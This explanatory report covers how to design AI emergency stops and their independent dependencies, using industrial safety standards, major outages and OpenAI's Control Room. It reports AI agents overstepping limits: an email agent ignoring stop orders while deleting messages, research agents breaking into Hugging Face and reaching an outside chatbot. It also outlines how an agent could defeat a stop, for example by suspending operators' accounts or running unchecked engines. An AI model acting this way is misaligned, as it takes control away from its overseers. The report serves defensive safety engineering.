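| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No requirement | General testing before sale |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No requirement | None; officials verify compliance after an emergency order |
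| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Broker, not customer, controls the safeguards | Yearly review |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Exchanges can cancel a firm's orders too | Yearly validation |
| ISO 13850 (machinery) | Implied by constant availability and priority | Mostly left to related standards |
| IEC 61511 (process plants) | Separate safety system, with a manual stop that bypasses its logic | Regular proof tests |

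### From "no software" to software proved separately

ISO leaves the electrical details of an emergency stop to IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Older editions of IEC 60204-1 required hard wiring for stops that cut power immediately. In a typical hard-wired circuit, current flows through the button and holds a heavy switch closed. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, a spring opens the switch, and the motor loses power. A cut wire, the most obvious fault, also stops the machine.

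The 1997 edition of the American standard, NFPA 79, similarly required these stops to consist of hard-wired electromechanical components, such as switches and relays, according to Control Design's *There's safety in machines*. The engineering blog post *fundamental of safety plc* (2010) adds that the stops could not depend on electronic hardware or software, or on commands sent over a network. Engineers distrusted programmable controllers, the small industrial computers that run machines, because it was hard to predict how they would behave when they failed, as *Programmable safety begets new standards* (2010) explains.

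In 2002 the American standard kept the rule but added an exception for electronic logic and networks. Christopher (2006), in *Machine Safety Update*, reprints the conditions:

- After any single failure, the controller has to shut the machine down in a safe state, keep it from running until somebody has corrected the fault, and prevent an unintended start afterwards.
- It has to protect people as well as a hard-wired system would.
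- Its design has to conform to an approved standard for such controllers.
- The equipment has to be "listed" for emergency stops, meaning that a recognized testing organization has evaluated it for that use.
- An electromechanical part still has to make the final cut in the power.

The international standard made a similar change in its fifth edition, published in 2005. In *Explaining the changes in the 2006 version of BS EN 60204-1*, Ives calls the acceptance of programmable safety systems the most important change in the British version. Ives worked for Pilz, which sells such systems. In the sixth edition, IEC (2016) revised the requirements for emergency stops again, along with those for "safe torque off", in which an electronic drive withholds the power that would turn the motor.

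The controllers that the new rules accept differ greatly from ordinary computers, so this history gives little support for running an AI system's stop on an ordinary computer. A standard controller detects only the errors that its programmer thought of. In the accepted controllers, the logic circuits contain several test points, a typical output has more than one way to interrupt the current, and the power supplies fail predictably, according to Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003). These controllers also compare the installed hardware and wiring with what the program expects, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Software and Firmware Based Safety Controllers*.

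Christopher describes how a controller can check that it has switched off an output by measuring the voltage there. If the voltage is still present, the output has failed, and a separate relay cuts power to the whole module. Staff also have to test each safety output at set intervals. The American standard refers to IEC 61508, which grades safety functions in four levels according to how likely they are to work when needed. At the third level, a rarely needed function may fail at most once in 1,000 demands.

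On this evidence, the change lets engineers use software if it is proved separately and they can show what it will do when it fails. The old rule avoided the problem of predicting software failures by banning software.

A second change, however, does weaken the principle of independence. A General Motors engineer told Christopher that the old circuit was a separate system laid over the machine's controls, whereas a programmable safety system becomes part of them. Joe Lazzara, the head of a safety equipment manufacturer, welcomed this change and told Christopher that the newest designs needed neither a separate safety network nor a separate safety controller. Such a design gives up separate parts and relies on the controller to detect its own faults. That may be reasonable for a machine whose failures engineers understand well.

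In return, the builders got programmable systems that can halt one part of an assembly line while the rest keeps running, and can show staff which guard is open. Hard-wired systems often had to cut power to many devices at once, including ones unrelated to the problem, and Control Design notes that the old circuits added wiring, cost and extra points of failure. Operators of AI systems would value the same selectivity, because people may hesitate to use a stop that takes down every customer's service to halt one agent.

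It is less certain whether the change made factories safer. Neither Christopher nor Control Design compares injuries before and after it, and many of the people they quote sold or installed the equipment. A year after the American rule changed, few builders had switched, partly because their customers still specified hard wiring. Seven years after the change, Plant Engineering's *All That Wire & Is It Safer?* reported that hundreds of safety controllers were in use in the United States and that the answer to the question in its title was "not so clear". Processing Magazine's *When less is more* argues for returning to hard-wired logic in refineries, but it relies heavily on what reads like a supplier's view.

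If an AI company wanted to follow the newer machinery rule, an ordinary production cluster would not meet the conditions. Nobody has certified its login service or job scheduler for emergency stops, and nobody can list what each will do after any single failure. The cluster also changes so often that any proof of compliance would soon be out of date. A small program that only refuses requests, runs on its own machines and rarely changes would be much easier to prove compliant. Even then, the 2002 rule would require a simpler device to perform the final cutoff.

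Security is a harder problem for AI than it was for factories. Tom Tomack, an engineer at a packaging machine builder, told Control Design in 2003 that the company tended to keep using relays because nobody could change them from outside, while a programmable controller was easier to modify without authorization. Tomack was presumably thinking of careless or dishonest people, but an AI agent with administrator rights could also reprogram the stop. Certification against random faults would not prevent that.

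## Listing everything the stop depends on

None of these rules includes a method for finding the parts that a stop shares with the system it halts. Engineers can usually name the obvious ones, such as the cluster and the login page. They are more likely to miss a part that works every day without attention, and to learn that it is shared during an outage.

### Tracing the route

A trace lists every service, device, credential and person the operator needs from the decision to stop the system until the model's output ends. It continues after the operator sends the command, because a command waiting in a queue has not stopped anything. Tracing probably works best if the operator goes through the steps while a colleague takes notes, because people who describe a routine from memory leave out what they do by habit.

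Each entry has its own dependencies, which also go on the list. The login page depends on network name resolution, and the phone depends on a mobile carrier. Tracing can end at something the system neither supplies nor can alter, such as a phone number printed on a card.

The team then checks whether the system they want to halt, or its failure, could make any item on the list unavailable. If so, the route has a circular dependency, meaning the operator needs the system to be working in order to stop it. The halt itself can also take away something the operator still needs. A laboratory that halts its clusters one after another might lose its login service with the first cluster and be unable to reach the second.

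GitHub keeps its own source code on github.com, so an outage would take away the code its engineers need to repair the site. It keeps a copy elsewhere for that reason. Other circular dependencies are harder to see. Suppose GitHub is down and an engineer runs a script to repair a database. The script might download a tool from GitHub, use a tool already on the machine that checks GitHub for updates before it starts, or call another internal service that does the downloading. GitHub used to ask each team to look for circular dependencies in its own scripts, but many went unnoticed until an incident.

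GitHub now runs each deployment script in its own compartment. A monitoring program intercepts the script's domain name lookups, blocks any that would create a circular dependency and records which command made them. It also lists every domain the script contacted. An AI company could run its stop procedure under similar monitoring and compare the result with the written list of dependencies. The program would not record people, door locks or passwords about to expire. If the script called another service, the program would presumably record the call but not what that service needed in turn.

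### A worked example

Suppose an AI laboratory runs an agent that handles routine computer administration. The agent can start jobs on the cluster and suspend staff accounts, but it cannot change the software on the underlying machines. At 3 am a manager decides to stop the agent and alerts the engineer on duty, who is at home. The table lists the steps that follow.

| Step | What it relies on | Loop? | Cure |
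|---|---|---|---|
| Phone alert to the engineer | A chat app that runs on the cluster | Yes: it fails with the cluster | An ordinary call to a printed number, with phones from two carriers |
| Single sign-on, one login for all the lab's tools | An outside supplier and the lab's list of accounts | Yes: the agent can suspend the engineer's account | An emergency account outside single sign-on that the agent cannot edit |
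| Remote network access | A gateway that checks users through single sign-on | Yes: a suspended account cannot get in | A line from another provider, with its own keys |
| Dashboard with the stop button | A web server on the cluster | Yes: it fails with the cluster | A small stop program saved on an emergency laptop |
| Network naming | Name servers on the machines that run cluster administration | Yes: they fail with those machines | Numerical addresses saved on the laptop |
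| Secrets store, which holds the passwords that programs use | A database that the agent also uses | Yes: the agent can overload it | A credential for the stop, kept in a safe |
| Cluster administration, which deletes the job | Servers that also take the agent's requests | Yes: the agent can overload them | A cutoff that does not need cluster administration |
| Machine, which ends the job | Its own power and operating system | No: the agent can change neither | None needed, though a hand-operated power switch would cover a frozen machine |

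Two of the looped steps, single sign-on and remote network access, do not run on the cluster. Their loops come from the agent's permissions, so a diagram of which program runs on which machine would not show them.

The naming loop is also easy to miss because it can stay hidden until a name server restarts. *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) describes how the hosting company Render ran into it in January 2022, when a surge in memory use overloaded the control plane of a cluster in Frankfurt. At first, engineers could not deploy new programs, but existing ones kept running. Then the engineers rebooted the control plane's machines, which also ran the name servers. A running name server could answer from memory without the control plane, but it needed the control plane to start. The name servers did not come back, and customers' running services began to fail.

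Render moved its name servers to other machines. When several of its control planes failed at once in May 2024, name lookups kept working and the damage was limited. Mauskop suspects that many companies still have the old setup because a common installation tool creates it by default. Anyone listing what a stop depends on should therefore ask whether each dependency can restart during the emergency, as well as whether it can keep running.

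A long route is less reliable than a short one, even without loops. If each of eight steps works 99.5 percent of the time and they fail independently, all eight work about 96 percent of the time, so the stop fails in roughly one emergency out of 25. Several of the cures in the table remove a step as well as a loop.

The fixes have their own dependencies, which also need tracing. The emergency laptop needs a charged battery and current addresses. The other provider's line may enter the building through the same duct as the main one. The engineer at home is too far from the safe to open it, so the lab needs either a second safe or a person on site.

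### Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021

Facebook had a separate emergency network but could not use it when the main one failed. The outage began during routine maintenance of the backbone, the fiber network that links the company's data centers. According to Facebook, a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity disconnected the entire backbone. A bug kept Facebook's tool for checking such commands from blocking it.

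Computers elsewhere on the internet then lost the ability to look up Facebook's domain names. Smaller Facebook facilities around the world answered these lookups and announced to the rest of the internet how to reach their name servers. Each facility was programmed to withdraw its announcements if it could not reach the data centers, since that normally meant its own connection was bad. When the backbone went down, all the facilities withdrew their announcements at once. The name servers were still running, but the rest of the internet had no route to them.

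In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx report that Cloudflare's engineers, watching from outside Facebook, saw a burst of routing changes begin at about 8:40 am California time. Facebook's domain name stopped working about ten minutes later and did not work again until 2:20 pm. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, puts the end of the outage at about 3:45 pm, more than seven hours after it began.

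Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centers over the network, and many of their tools for investigating outages relied on the company's own naming system. Popular Science's *What we know about why Facebook went down* adds that employees reportedly could not make calls on company phones or receive outside email.

The emergency network should have helped at this point, but the company reported, "Our primary and out-of-band network access was down". It did not explain why, as TechTarget's *3 lessons from the 2021 Facebook outage for network pros* points out. The emergency network might have shared the backbone's fiber, naming or login service. It might also have broken earlier for an unrelated reason, without anyone noticing. These faults would need different repairs, so other companies cannot simply copy Facebook's fix. But the failure does show that a list of what a stop depends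 on should include any out-of-band network it uses, along with that network's own cables, power supply, names and passwords.

Facebook had to send engineers to the data centers. The buildings are designed to be hard to enter, and the equipment inside is hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers lost more time on security procedures. Employees told *The New York Times* that their digital badges had stopped working and that security engineers could not enter server areas, according to Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage*. Facebook's own account does not mention badges. If the employees were right, the locks depended on something that failed in the same outage as the network.

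### Rogers, July 8, 2022

Nine months later, the Canadian telephone and internet company Rogers lost its whole network, cutting off service to more than 12 million customers. Its dependency loops are better documented than Facebook's because Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an outside review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

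At 4:43 am, during an upgrade, Rogers staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed on. The excess flooded the routers at the core of the network, and within 15 minutes they could no longer process traffic. Both mobile and home internet services ran through that core.

So did the management network, which engineers used to reach the routers and repair them. Neither the operations center nor other important sites had a backup link from another provider. Rogers had to send people to the routers. The engineers didn't have the routers' error logs and had several recent changes to suspect, so they first concentrated on the core routers that had crashed. The fault was in the routers that had flooded them. The engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause.

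Rogers staff also had trouble talking to one another, because most of them used Rogers phones and Rogers internet at home. An incident manager opened a conference call 47 minutes after the faulty change, but many of the people who were needed had no service. Staff reached the operations center after two hours and seven minutes. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending SIM cards from other carriers to its remote sites so employees could use their phones. An AI operator in the same position might have a working stop button but no way to learn that someone wanted it pressed.

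Xona Partners found the architecture of the Rogers network typical of a large national carrier, and Rogers had a continuity team, a plan for major incidents and drills. The drills had not revealed the missing phones or backup links. This supports tracing what the stop depends on separately from any general review of reliability, since a network can be well protected against ordinary faults and still be needed for its own repair.

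Rogers has since built a management network with its own core, added links from other providers and given its incident team backup phones. In a July 2026 letter listed in CRTC's *General Information* on the outage, Rogers repeated that it had carried out all of the review's recommendations by July 2025.

### Cloudflare's login page

On November 18, 2025, an outage at Cloudflare locked customers out of the dashboard where they change their settings, although the dashboard itself mostly worked. Cloudflare's chief executive traced the outage to an oversized file that crashed the software handling traffic across the company's network (Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The outage also took down Turnstile, a service that checks that a visitor to a web page is human, which Cloudflare used on the dashboard's login page. Customers who had already logged in or had an access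 token for programs could carry on, but most others could not log in.

The lockout came in two parts. From 11:30 to 13:10 Universal Time, the dashboard also lacked a data store that ran through the failed software. The dashboard recovered when engineers routed the data store around that software. After they restored the correct file, so many people tried to log in that the dashboard was overloaded from 14:40 to 15:30. Operators of an AI system could face the same delay if a model misbehaved again just after an outage, when everyone else was logging back in.

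Cloudflare's status page also went down that day, although it ran entirely on other companies' equipment. The timing was a coincidence, but it led some engineers to suspect an attack on both.

Cloudflare's staff had also lost access to their repair tools. In December 2025, Cloudflare promised to remove circular dependencies or give people a quick way around them. By spring 2026, it had audited the tools that engineers need to observe, debug and change its systems. Before it built backup logins, only a handful of people could use its emergency "break-glass" routes, and those routes reached few tools. In its report on the finished work, Cloudflare was much more specific about staff than about customers, and did not mention whether the dashboard still needs Turnstile.

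### Amazon's recovery switches

Amazon's Application Recovery Controller (ARC) avoids many of the loops in the table. It gives customers on-off switches for moving traffic away from a failing site. When an operator flips one, ARC changes a health check in Amazon's naming service, which then directs new visitors to another site, according to AWS's *Routing control components*. The operator could also redirect visitors by editing the naming records by hand, but that would require the naming service's control plane. AWS designs the part of the service that answers lookups and evaluates health checks to be available 100 percent of the time.

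The switches do not depend on any one location. AWS's *Amazon Region availability for routing control* explains that ARC stores their settings on five endpoints (addresses that accept commands) in five regions. A change goes through when a quorum of the five agrees. If that means a simple majority, as it usually does, an operator can still flip a switch when two regions are down. Whole regions do fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes problems in Northern Virginia that began late on October 19, 2025, and lasted more than 14 hours.

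Creating a switch is less reliable than flipping one. AWS's *Data and control planes for routing control* states that the part of the system that creates switches is not highly available, so customers have to create them in advance.

AWS's *Best practices for routing control in ARC* then removes loops from the operator's side:

- Customers should save the five endpoint addresses locally, since they may be unable to look them up during a failure.
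- They should create long-lived credentials just for recovery and keep them in a physical safe or a virtual vault, while using ordinary single sign-on for everything else.
- They should send the order from a command-line tool or their own program, because the web console is less reliable.
- They should pick an endpoint at random and try another if it does not respond.

An AI company could copy nearly all of this for the route to its stop, but ARC would make a poor emergency stop because it redirects new connections and leaves existing ones open. AWS suggests letting computers remember a looked-up address for 60 or 120 seconds. Its load balancer, which spreads requests among servers, keeps a connection open for up to an hour by default, and AWS recommends shortening this, for example to 300 seconds. With settings of 120 and 300 seconds, a user who connected just before the old address expired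 could keep reaching the failing site for about seven minutes after the operator flipped the switch. The switch would have no effect on a training run that receives no visitors.

ARC also has safety rules that block harmful combinations of settings. A customer might sensibly forbid turning off every site at once, but someone halting a dangerous model would want to do that. AWS lets operators override the rules, but they need to know how before the emergency. The five endpoints are in different places, but they belong to one company and presumably run the same software, so a bug could affect them all.

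### Google's emergency access

Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* covers the people and passwords at the start of the route. The advice is in the emergency access section of the chapter by Joyner and colleagues, who otherwise advise companies to use their normal tools in an emergency.

Google places racks of equipment in different parts of the world, each with its own remote access, communications and alternative networking. In a global outage, staff begin with whichever racks they can reach and work outward. Joyner and colleagues acknowledge that separate groups may not know where they are most needed and may make divergent changes. This should be less of a problem for a stop than for a repair, because groups need little coordination to switch off the same model.

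Emergency credentials, which have to bypass the usual single sign-on, also need to outlast the outage. Security teams prefer credentials that expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless, but an eight-hour credential would have expired long before Rogers found its faulty change. Joyner and colleagues accept longer lifetimes despite the added risk. They also warn against issuing emergency credentials on a fixed schedule, because an outage may begin just before the current ones expire.

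Google Cloud gives more exact instructions, recommending that customers keep two to five emergency accounts that are not assigned to any one employee and are exempt from single sign-on. Each should have a strong password and at least two physical security keys, in case one breaks. Customers should store the passwords and keys in separate places, using safes in several offices, and should not rely on a software password manager. At least one account should also be exempt from rules that restrict access based on circumstances such as location, since a mistake in those rules could lock everyone out.

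For communications, Joyner and colleagues advise choosing a tool with few dependencies and checking that staff can reach it when the company's own systems are down. Many phone systems now run over the internet, so conference calls by phone may fail in an outage too. A company can host its own simple chat server, which is reliable but less secure. Staff may also need to avoid the usual chat because an intruder could be reading it. The same precaution would apply to an agent with access to staff messages, which could learn of a plan to halt it.

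### The price of a separate route

A route that nobody uses tends to stop working because passwords expire, addresses change, and the one engineer who knew the procedure leaves. Joyner and colleagues add that people under stress may be unable to operate unfamiliar tools even when the tools work. Google therefore built an emergency mode into Chrome, which its staff already use for remote access. The chapter also recommends requiring staff to practice at set intervals.

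Joyner and colleagues also suggest, in a footnote, that a method that works in emergencies because it has few dependencies should become the standard method. For an AI laboratory, this could mean using the emergency method to end ordinary test jobs every week. Regular use would reveal an expired key or a changed address sooner than an annual review. But more people would have the credentials, which would make them easier to steal.

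Every extra way into a system is also available to attackers. Google Cloud warns that if a backup login system is weaker than the main one, the customer's whole environment may be less secure while the backup is in use. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that some websites bypassed Cloudflare during the November outage, but may have exposed themselves to the attacks it normally blocks. After its own outage, Facebook concluded that tight everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

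That choice is defensible for a social network, where an outage mainly costs money and inconveniences people, but harder to defend for a system that may be doing harm while engineers wait to get in. Separation also does not always weaken security. Xona Partners argue that a separate management network is easier to protect than one that shares equipment with customers' traffic, because customers normally cannot reach it.

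An emergency stop can also be safer than the access that Facebook and Google needed for repairs, because its credential needs permission only to halt. Google Cloud's emergency accounts have to be powerful enough to correct any misconfiguration, so a thief who obtained one could do almost anything. A thief who obtained a stop credential could at worst cause an unnecessary stop. That might waste a few hours of computing on a research run, but it could be a serious attack if hospitals rely on the model, so the credential still belongs in a safe. A safe also keeps it away from the agent, which might be able to read a password stored on the lab's network.

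## Choosing which part of an AI system to cut off

A stop credential in a safe is useful only if it cuts off something the system needs, and an AI agent needs several things. Suppose an agent is tidying up a company's files. A program called the workload sends the task to an inference engine, the software that runs a trained model. The model might respond with a command to delete a folder. The workload carries out the command, using a network to reach the storage service and a password to get into it. Then it sends the result to the engine and requests the next command. Cluster administration started both programs, and their machines need electricity.

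Staff can break this cycle at any point. A cut is stronger the less it relies on the system's cooperation. The weakest cut is a message to the agent, and the strongest is switching off the power, which works whatever the system does. However, stronger cuts usually halt more than the operator intended.

### Asking the agent to stop

Typing "stop" is easy, but it did not work in February 2026 for Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who was using an agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. Yue had told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing without approval, according to TechBriefly (2026). It performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but deleted more than 200 emails after Yue connected it to her main inbox.

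The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during compaction, in which software shortens the record of a long session so that the model can still read all of it. The entry describes the deletion only as attempted.

That explains why the deletions began, but not why Yue could not stop them. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue repeatedly tries to stop the agent by chat while it keeps running commands to delete email in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes a message from Yue to the agent saying that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer.

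A typed order to stop can fail in at least two places. The workload may not deliver it until the agent finishes its current series of commands, or the model may read it and carry on. Someone watching from a phone may not be able to tell which happened. Yue avoided both problems by killing the processes, but had to be close enough to run to the computer.

OpenAI found a similar weakness in a model it had trained to work alone for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and training them to remember helped. The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user decides whether to let the model continue. Training makes a typed order more likely to work, but a pause doesn't require the model to remember anything.

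A message to the agent is still worth sending while a colleague prepares a stronger cutoff, unless the agent may be working against its operators, in which case the message would warn it.

### Stops built into the program

A programmer can build the stop into the workload. Before each step, the program checks for a stop signal, such as an entry in a database, and exits if it finds one. The model is not involved in this check, so the stop does not depend on the model's memory or goals.

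But the check works only if the program reaches it. A program stuck waiting for a reply may never get there, and a later change to the code can disable the check without anyone noticing, as happened with Knight Capital's Power Peg.

An agent can also disable a nearby stop by accident. OpenAI describes a model whose commands kept freezing. To clear the blockage, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill in its part of the cluster. The command timed out, and OpenAI rated the incident low severity. If the command had worked, it would also have killed any stop program running there that the model had permission to kill.

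A settings flag is slightly stronger, because staff can change it from outside the program. Meta uses such flags on a very large scale. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets Meta's operators turn off less important features when its services are overloaded. Product developers define the switches, called knobs, and the system automatically tests how each one affects the product and the infrastructure. Meta has used the system during worldwide surges in demand and large infrastructure failures, so flags can work in bad conditions.

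Unlike an emergency stop, Defcon is meant to turn features off gradually so that the rest of the site keeps running, and its operators can expect the programs to obey. Its automatic testing is the part most worth copying, because operators learn what a switch will do before they need it.

A flag saves time because nobody has to build or install new code. The new value still has to reach every machine, and it may travel through the same delivery system as other settings, in which case it won't arrive if that system fails. At a company that stages flag changes as cautiously as AWS does, it could take days to arrive everywhere. A flag also shares the main weakness of any check in the workload's code, which is that the program has to read it and act on it.

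Unleash, a company that sells software for managing flags, concedes that a simple flag would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI already had such software from buying the flag company Statsig the year before. Flags can turn off the parts of a program that its developers planned for, but those agents were moving through infrastructure that flags do not control.

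### Deleting the job

Cluster administration can end a workload even if the workload's own code is broken. Kubernetes, the system OpenAI uses, first signals the program to exit and by default waits up to 30 seconds before killing it. An administrator can cut this wait to zero. The command fails if cluster administration cannot process it, which was the problem in OpenAI's December 2024 outage.

Operators may also be wrong about what a cluster is doing. The faulty code that OpenAI rolled back in July 2025 had reached a control plane that mainly managed low-priority jobs. OpenAI found that this control plane also managed some of the inference engines that served the public. Requests to one model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search function had many more errors for about 35 minutes. Halting everything on that cluster to stop a research agent would also have caused a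 public outage. OpenAI has since added safeguards to keep public services off the cluster.

A gentler option is to pause the scheduler, which assigns work to machines. This keeps new jobs from starting but doesn't stop running ones, so it is mainly useful for keeping a halted job from restarting. A pause can also cause problems when it ends. OpenAI reported an incident in which an automatic safeguard paused some scheduling while the systems that divide computing capacity among models kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and removed several inference engines from service, disrupting many models for about 30 minutes.

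Deleting an agent's job does not stop anything the agent has already started elsewhere, such as a program on a rented server outside the cluster.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI cuts off workloads at the inference engine. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research workload requesting output from a model and can quickly stop any of them. The company announced the system on November 9, 2026, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The system covers training experiments, evaluations and large data-processing jobs.

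ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) goes through the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code asks Control Room for an identifier. A job that involves agents also needs an approved safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the job is safe enough to run.
2. The job attaches its identifier to every request for model output.
3. Before answering a request, the inference engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
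4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The next time an engine checks that identifier, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

One job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs. The stop applies to the job's identifier, so every engine rejects the halted job's requests, whichever model they are for. Other jobs on the same engines continue, whereas switching off a machine would stop every job running on it.

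OpenAI says a job loses its ability to make progress at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* attributes the delay to caching. Because there are so many requests, engines reuse recent permissions for a short time, which makes each permission a kind of lease. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. In the published sequence, the engine checks for permission before it answers a request, but a model can take several minutes to produce a single long answer. The 35-second limit can hold for such an answer only if the engine also checks while the model is producing it, or has some other way to cut it short.

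The 35 seconds are counted only from when the order arrives. When a monitor flags a problem in a training run or an evaluation in which a model uses tools, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If staff took the full 30 minutes, eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten the total delay by less than 2 percent. It would matter much more when a monitor sends the order itself, which OpenAI allows in serious cases.

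Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic tested the automated monitoring it used for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of them every time and caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI's monitors may perform better or worse, but someone or something has to flag a job before it can be cut off.

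Many researchers and teams write OpenAI's workload code, and they change it often. Raj reports that OpenAI therefore considered it unsuitable for critical safety protections. A stop in that code would have to be correct in every experiment, including those written in a hurry. By contrast, all of OpenAI's research uses only a few versions of the engine, the code that produces model output, and the company deploys that code centrally. Engineers can build and maintain the stop in those few places, and it will still work if an experiment is full of bugs.

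The choice also means that the workload keeps running after the stop. The engines refuse its requests for output, but it can still do work that needs no model. For example, if the workload has already started a script that an agent wrote to copy files, the script could run to the end. To prevent that, staff would also have to stop the job itself, revoke its credentials or cut off its network access. The advantage of leaving the workload running is that the program stays in memory and may show investigators what the agent was doing.

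Control Room fails closed, so the engines reject all requests if a fault or deliberate tampering takes the service down. At the time of the announcement, this arrangement covered all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to the remaining research within days.

The stop would not work on an engine that runs without checking for permission. OpenAI therefore searches continually, using both ordinary programs and AI agents, for engines that lack the check or have it turned off, whether by accident or on purpose. These searches find an unauthorized engine only after it has started, so the protection depends on how often the searches run. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent assessment of whether the check can still be bypassed.

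A job could also get output from a model that OpenAI does not run, as one of OpenAI's research agents did in September 2026 when it reached an outside chatbot. Control Room cannot affect another company's engines, so stopping that kind of escape requires cutting the network connection.

**What Control Room still shares with the jobs it halts.** OpenAI built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail. Its link to the engines hardly needs to be independent, because losing that link stops the output anyway. The operators' route does need to be independent, because if staff cannot log in while Control Room is running properly, it will keep granting permission to a job that nobody can cancel.

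If Control Room's operators log in through OpenAI's usual system, Entra ID, an agent that could suspend their accounts could prevent them from stopping its job. Entra ID could also lock operators out by mistake. According to OpenAI, it detects unusual logins and applies extra verification to sessions that look risky, and an engineer logging in from a borrowed laptop at 3 am may well look unusual. If Control Room runs on the same clusters as the research, a fault in cluster administration could take it down, which would stop the agent's output but also everyone else's.

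Engineers locked out of Control Room could disconnect its servers as a crude fallback. Once the cached permissions expired, every engine would reject all requests. This would halt all of OpenAI's research to stop one job, but it would not require a login.

The engine is the only part that the mechanism must share with the system it halts. The engine both runs the model and enforces the stop, so anyone or anything that can alter it can remove the check. This risk seems reasonable for a job that can only send requests, but it is larger for an agent with permission to change the software on the machines that run the engines.

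Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the models that other companies rent from OpenAI. OpenAI considers its public systems more centralized and already has tools for taking a model offline in them, but Diario TI points out that the company gives no times for those tools.

A company that rents a model can get a similar cut from its supplier. Turbot (2026), which sells software for enforcing a company's rules on its use of OpenAI's models, recommends setting the rate limit for a forbidden model to zero, so that OpenAI refuses requests for it. This works even if the customer's own program is out of control. Turbot also offers a control that resets the limit to zero whenever a forbidden model reappears, which suggests that a single change may not last. A zero limit also would not stop an agent that held a key to another supplier's model.

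### Cutting off access to everything else

Staff can also leave the model running and cut off the resources the agent uses to act. Axios reports that MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that targets the resources agents need.

Credentials are the resource that can be cut off most selectively. If an agent has its own key to the email system, that system's administrator can cancel the key, and the agent loses its access however the model behaves. Neither the agent's developers nor the company that runs the model needs to cooperate, so this method is especially useful to a business whose agent runs on somebody else's computers. Yue could have withdrawn OpenClaw's access to the inbox through the email provider, if the provider's settings were accessible from a phone.

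How quickly the cut takes effect depends on how each service checks credentials. Some check with a central login service every time, so a cancellation works almost at once. Others accept a signed pass until it expires, even if it has been cancelled, so a one-hour pass can keep working for most of an hour after the cancellation. Connections that are already open may also keep working.

Finding all the credentials is harder. An agent that can read a company's files may have found passwords that nobody gave it, and one with administrator rights may have created new accounts. Several programs may also share one key, so canceling it would break them all. Both problems are much smaller if every agent has its own credentials from the beginning, with permission for only a few services.

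A technician can cut the network without a list of credentials, by turning off a connection at a switch or firewall or by pulling out a cable. An agent on a disconnected machine can still use whatever is on that machine, including files and any model that runs there, but it cannot affect anything else. A large training run would stall because its machines constantly exchange results, but a small one on a single machine could continue for days.

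Cutting network access is the natural choice for an agent that is breaking into other systems. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated its workloads from one another more tightly and restricted their internet access, which leaves fewer connections to cut in an emergency.

The main drawback is that many other things use the same connections. In an outage that OpenAI attributes to one of its infrastructure suppliers, an automated system extended routine network maintenance to more devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic within and between regions. OpenAI's services could no longer reliably reach services they relied on. Users of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's developer interface had errors and delays, and file search and image moderation were also affected. More problems began when the supplier's automatic defenses against attack traffic switched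 on in additional regions.

The network cut that day was unintentional, but an operator who removed the wrong route in an emergency could cause the same damage. The loss of image moderation shows that a broad cut can disable safety checks while leaving the product partly available. A broad cut could also block an order for another stop sent over the same network. Cutting the connection at the port of the agent's machine avoids most of these problems, but somebody has to know which machine the agent is on.

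### Switching off the power

Cutting the power stops the machines it reaches more completely than any other cut, because a machine without electricity cannot run a model, whatever has happened to its software.

Staff have to open the right switch, however. Data centers have batteries and generators that take over when grid power fails, so opening the breaker where grid power enters the building may have no effect on the servers. The switch has to be between the batteries and the machines. Some server rooms have emergency power-off buttons that disconnect everything in the room, mainly to protect people from fire and electric shock. Since one press halts every customer's work in the room, operators have good reason to cover the button and limit who can reach it, but both measures slow an emergency shutdown.

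Cluster management software may also respond to a power cut by restarting the jobs on working machines elsewhere, so an agent switched off in one room could resume in another. It might resume in the original room too when somebody restores the power. A model that serves the public usually runs in several data centers, so one button would stop only part of it.

A halted training run loses any progress since its last saved copy, and a sudden loss of power can damage stored data. These losses are acceptable if the alternative is serious harm, but they may make staff hesitate to trigger a stop.

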